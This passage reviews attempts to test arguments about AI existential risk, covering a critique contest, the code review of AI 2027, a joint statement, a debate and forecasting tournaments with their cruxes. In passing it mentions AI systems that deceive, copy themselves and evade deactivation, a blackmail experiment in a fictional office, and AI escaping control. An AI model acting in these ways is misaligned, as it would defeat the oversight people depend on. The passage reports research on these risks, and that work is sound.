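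The top prizes went to detailed examinations of numerical models, which doesn't fit Alexander's complaint. Alex Bates criticised GiveWell's method of comparing charities. Jennifer Lin reviewed a forecast that used the brain's computing power to estimate when AI might transform the world. Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to dismiss, because both winners were trying to improve calculations the movement already used. Lin's review was also more about when AI might transform the world than about how dangerous it would be.

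In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered far more money for criticism of its own beliefs about AI. It published its probabilities, including a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million for an entry that changed those probabilities enough. FTX failed that November, before the fund could judge the contest.

Open Philanthropy (2022) had praised the competition and planned one of its own. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called the new contest a "spiritual successor" to the earlier one, with much smaller prizes. They hoped to encourage people who had already started writing for the Future Fund. The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners.

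| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AI to transform the world within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence for a sudden leap |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Deceptive AI is less than 1 percent likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can suggest starting estimates of the risk |
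| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that imitates people is probably safe from causing extinction |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking uncertainty into account gives a lower estimate of the risk |

None of the well-known outside critics won a prize, and several winners were already taking part in discussions of AI risk. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views.

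When a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had moved, Schukraft said that its staff had various opinions and that even the judges' views hadn't collectively moved "a ton". The judges had warned that they didn't endorse every winning argument and sometimes liked an entry because it clearly stated a view they rejected. That is a reasonable way to choose a good essay, but readers couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded the judges. Mowshowitz expected that almost no one would know what to do with the entries.

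Readers also criticized particular winners. One, by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, argued that people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates. It concluded that low rates imply either that markets are wrong or that such AI isn't close. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and regretted not entering it in the contest. Eth thought it was obvious that markets didn't expect advanced AI. Barnett answered that it is worthwhile to check even an obvious theory against precise predictions. But he doubted this prediction, because excitement about AI might make people more willing to invest and so lower rates.

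Bates combined forecasters' estimates using a geometric mean, which gives low estimates a lot of weight. One reader noted that a single estimate of zero would reduce the answer to zero, and another that an ordinary average would give 9.7 percent. A third defended the method, which has a good record in forecasting, but thought Bates had made a worse mistake by treating the stages of the argument as independent. These serious technical objections suggest that the judges' main failing was not that they favored vague criticism. The contest would have been more useful if it had required the judges to publish their own assessments and the winners to answer the best replies.

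### Checking the code of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, along with its forecasting methods, code and an offer to pay for corrections. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. But Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he was disappointed by how little good work had built on it.

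The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. Titotal had planned to ignore the AI 2027 scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading. The critique is almost as long as the document it criticises, and covers only the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply.

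Titotal's main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent. It describes how quickly AI learns to complete longer tasks. The task length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. Adding up all the doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, no matter how short the tasks AI can do at the start. One reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters could defend the curve as a short-term approximation, but this test shows how little its prediction depended on what AI could already do.

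Titotal also found that the code implied help from AI had already made AI research about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the speed-up at 3 to 30 percent. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared as the project's prediction didn't come from the model. Titotal then drew six curves that could arguably fit the same data, with arrival dates ranging from less than a year away to never.

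Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and he replied publicly the day it appeared. He acknowledged several mistakes, agreed to remove one argument and promised titotal $500. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's median much, then added a note that it might. Titotal also made corrections and apologised for calling one omission a falsehood when the missing figure was in a table.

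AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reports that fixing the error about the speed of research moved the median date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus some smaller ones by the team, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Johnson also received $500.

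The two sides still disagreed about the curve. The forecasters admitted that their argument for it had been underdeveloped, but after more thought decided they should have given accelerating growth more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length by definition. They also rejected titotal's view that nobody should base life decisions on such a weak model. People deciding whether to go to law school, for example, have to make some assumption about AI, and the forecasters thought a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

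New evidence has since moved the forecasts again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. So although titotal was right about many faults in the model, those faults don't show that its dates were far wrong. In the same update, the team says that relying on task length has "huge weaknesses", partly because the result depends so heavily on assumptions about accelerating growth. The team now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, so this disagreement matters less.

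In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for doing the mathematics, sharing code and letting the forecasters respond. Titotal's critique was narrow, since it concerned the date of one milestone and not whether AI would be dangerous, but fixing the mistakes it identified moved the model's median by nine months.

### A statement by opponents

The *AI 2027* team also held several debates with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow change under human control. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the essay's claims. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

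Two months later, members of both teams published a list of things they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a two-day workshop that July, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views.

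The statement in Asterisk has 11 points. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do, and that AI would not be normal if such a system arrived within the next decade. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should not rely on alignment as their only defence, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also support independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

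Nobody announced a change of mind, and some of the agreement follows from how the teams defined their terms. But Narayanan and Kapoor did say that if such a system were developed and deployed within the next decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The statement also clarifies the main points still in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think building such a system requires slow feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, and expects controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

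Agreement between opponents doesn't make a prediction reliable. Both teams thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026, although people still chose many of the problems.

### A staged debate for comparison

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series funded by a charitable foundation, held a debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and support fell by a few percentage points after the debate. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

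All four speakers were well qualified, and two were prominent outside critics. But the motion didn't say how large a risk counts as a threat, so a speaker who thought the risk was 1 percent could have argued for either side. The speakers had only minutes to answer each other, and none of them had to defend specific premises or estimates. Winning an audience vote also takes a different skill from finding an error in someone's reasoning.

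| Arrangement | Who paid | What critics could check | Reply | Change in stated views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | Nobody | Each other's posts | Over several weeks | None on the main question |
| Karnofsky's critique | Nobody beyond his employer | The institute's writing and record | Before and after publication | The institute accepted some complaints, and Karnofsky later came to share its concern |
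| Reviews of Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, including a $231,000 contract | A report with numbered premises and probabilities | Written replies to several reviewers | Small changes by Garfinkel and Carlsmith |
| 2023 Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy, $225,000 | Whatever entrants chose | No published assessment of each entry | Judges moved little |
| Titotal on *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, $500 | Data, code and a written method | The same day, then at length | Direct fixes moved the model's median by 9 months, or 27 months with Johnson's and the team's own corrections |
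| Joint statement | A policy institute hosted the workshop | Two published essays | Drafting together | None announced, but clearer cruxes |
| Munk Debate | A charitable foundation | Nothing specific | Within minutes | A small shift in the audience |

The productive cases had a fixed text, enough time to study it, and someone who was expected to answer. In titotal's case, access to data and code mattered most, because both sides could run the same calculation and see who was right. Payment seems to matter less, since titotal worked in spare time for a reward smaller than many people would earn in a week, and Karnofsky's influence came from advising donors. Money can still bring in people who wouldn't otherwise take part, as it did with the superforecasters.

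These cases differ in too many ways to show which feature caused the changes. Admitting a mistake in a program is also much easier than changing a judgement about whether AI will seek power. Carlsmith's numbered premises were the nearest equivalent to open code for that kind of judgement. Reviewers could see exactly where they disagreed with him, but neither side could use the premises to prove the other wrong.

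## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaboration

Carlsmith and his reviewers disagreed about events decades away. Forecasters have tried to get round this problem by also asking about the next few years, since those predictions can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, tried this on a large scale in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament, which Open Philanthropy later rewarded, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

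The tournament had 172 questions and ran from June to October. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' accuracy. Anyone with a convincing argument therefore had a reason to share it.

The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent for catastrophe and 0.38 percent for extinction. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for the others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability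 forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Scott Alexander, an insider, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months' discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. One participant hadn't noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion within teams faded as the tournament went on. These are versions of the ignorance explanation, which Field later tested with a survey and the institute tested with a second, more intensive study.

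### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second study, an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained that estimate well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended people for the concerned group and some of the material the sceptics read.

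The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in online when a discussion turned combative.

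| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

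Argument explains little of even the small convergence in the second and third rows. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their average fell.

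At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other side's case closely resembled what that side had written. One sceptic, giving the case for concern, even criticised the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, though they allow that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach. The concerned participants had also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

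The study can't show what share of informed people remain sceptical, because the institute chose sceptics who had already spent four months in a tournament about existential risk without becoming very worried. Anyone the arguments had persuaded by then would not have qualified. But the study does count against Yampolskiy's view that an intelligent person could hardly study the best work on AI risk and stay unconvinced.

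### What a crux measures

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that each forecaster answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. Nearly all the questions were about events before the end of 2030.

A useful crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 20 percent, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. The study's "value of information" measures how far Alice should expect her estimate to move in either direction.

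A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's estimates. In an ideal case, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely.

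Rosenberg and colleagues found nothing like this. Their best crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. They illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
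|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two probabilities of a yes into one, about 22 percent. Weighting the last two gaps by that probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale they use to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

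A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. The expected gap shrinks only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. If they had agreed on the chance of a yes, the average gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, because each person's possible estimates average out to their current one. A single near-term question can therefore do little to bring together people who disagree this much. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the study that if one question could settle most of the disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

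The other cruxes show why the groups had such trouble persuading each other. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Shah, halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. Both groups gave a 5 percent chance of someone finding a convincing theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median to 2 percent and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

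Some popular topics of debate mattered to neither side. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it, or if AI became a partisan issue. Explosive growth by 2070, defined as more than 15 percent in some year, did matter to many participants, but they disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, while eight thought it would be a sign of less, because people who had got that much useful work out of AI might have learned to control it.

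These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was about two separate incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened rose to 37 percent. When they spent an hour, it was 17 percent, lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The figure of about 5 percent for the best crux is therefore only a rough guide.

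The Effective Altruism Forum post *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* praises the collaboration as the best of the institute's attempts to explain its forecasts, but complains that the cruxes don't help readers improve their own picture of the world. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, because knowing that an answer would lower somebody's estimate by three points doesn't tell you why. The participants' written comments are more useful for understanding their reasons.

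### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the long run. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 30 percent.

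| Period in which AI causes one of the bad outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group puts most of the risk in the near future, while the sceptics spread it over centuries.

Both groups expected that by 2100 there would be "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave several reasons why AI might then take centuries to displace humanity. The last few percent of tasks may be the ones that matter most, as with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI needs physical abilities to gather physical resources. Societies may also not use powerful AI widely, either by choice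 or because it is too expensive. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

The two groups agree about the thousand-year risk partly because the question is broad. It includes disasters that people deliberately cause with AI, which a critic can fear without accepting that AI will have dangerous goals. On the narrower question of whether an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, their medians were 12 percent and 0.02 percent, a 600-fold difference.

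The study's main question was also narrower than the catastrophe argument. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over billions of people would not have counted. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI, and said the focus on extinction might be misleading. The sceptics' 0.12 percent may therefore understate how likely they think permanent disempowerment is. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

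### Why informed sceptics stayed sceptical

The sceptics mostly gave general reasons. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, expected the world to change slowly, and thought it would be very hard to kill everybody. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which accompanied an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient. The superforecasters in METR's later pilot survey gave similar reasons.

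The concerned group started instead from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, others often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer. Each side also thought that the outcome the other expected required many things to happen, which is the problem Soares raised about multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises.

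These results count against the complaint that critics don't engage with the argument. The median sceptic had spent two full working weeks on it and could state it well. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues warn concerned readers that they may be disappointed to find few specific refutations in the sceptics' answers. "Long chains of theory usually fail" is a reason to trust every premise less without identifying a faulty one, so an insider looking for a point-by-point reply could easily mistake it for a refusal to give one.

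Whether it is a good reason depends on how often such arguments have failed in the past. One concerned participant, asked to list the sceptics' best arguments, included the point that arguments with many steps, vague terms and no direct evidence are often wrong. But the expectation of slow change also depends on which past changes someone chooses to compare with this one. The sceptics said their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent, if METR found the dangerous abilities described in the best crux. That is still one-twentieth of the concerned group's final estimate, but it means that experimental results could change the sceptics' minds even though theoretical arguments had not.

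A strong objection should be able to change an informed believer's estimate. The sceptics' case did badly by that test, because hardly any concerned participants said it had changed their minds. The believers' case did just as badly with informed sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people differ so much over what counts as good evidence, but they suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all play a part.

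### How other adversarial collaborations ended

Adversarial collaborations often end without converting anyone. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics, for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people "just open [their minds] a little wider".

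No scholar said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five thought their opponent's views had changed too little given the evidence. Still, most rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would do so only in the right circumstances. They advised choosing opponents carefully, appointing a neutral referee and writing down everyone's predictions in advance.

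The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to one. Tetlock also helped run the AI study and has long promoted adversarial collaboration. The comparison with AI is imperfect too, because most of these scholars had designed an experiment together and seen its results, while Blake and Yael could only predict how they would react to evidence that might not arrive until 2030.

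### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and both groups had given low odds to the actual outcome in all four.

| Result that AI achieved | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
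|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Expecting slow change would therefore have made forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

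Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy also had no clear link to their estimates of long-term risk.

The concerned side can reasonably say that the sceptics' habit of expecting slow change has misled them about AI. That should weaken the claim that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI. But the four results all measure progress on tests, while the sceptics' other reasons concern what AI will want, how hard it is to kill everybody and how people will respond.

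In June 2025 the institute started a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In its first three rounds, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons.

The institute misworded the panel's best-known early result. It reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance to slow progress. But the experts had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. Someone who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30, whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote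 doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. A reader pointed out the error online in November 2025. Titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, agreed, discussed it with the institute and published a full explanation, and the institute corrected its wording.

Most of the 2023 cruxes remain open because the questions run until 2030. The best one requires an evaluator to conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown in the real world. Anthropic's blackmail experiment doesn't count, because it took place in a fictional office. AI has since met the conditions of another crux, on any ordinary reading, by solving new mathematical problems. The sceptics had given this a 20 percent chance by 2030 and the concerned group 10 percent. This result makes little difference to the dispute, because the median sceptic had said it would leave the risk at about 0.1 percent,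 and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened.
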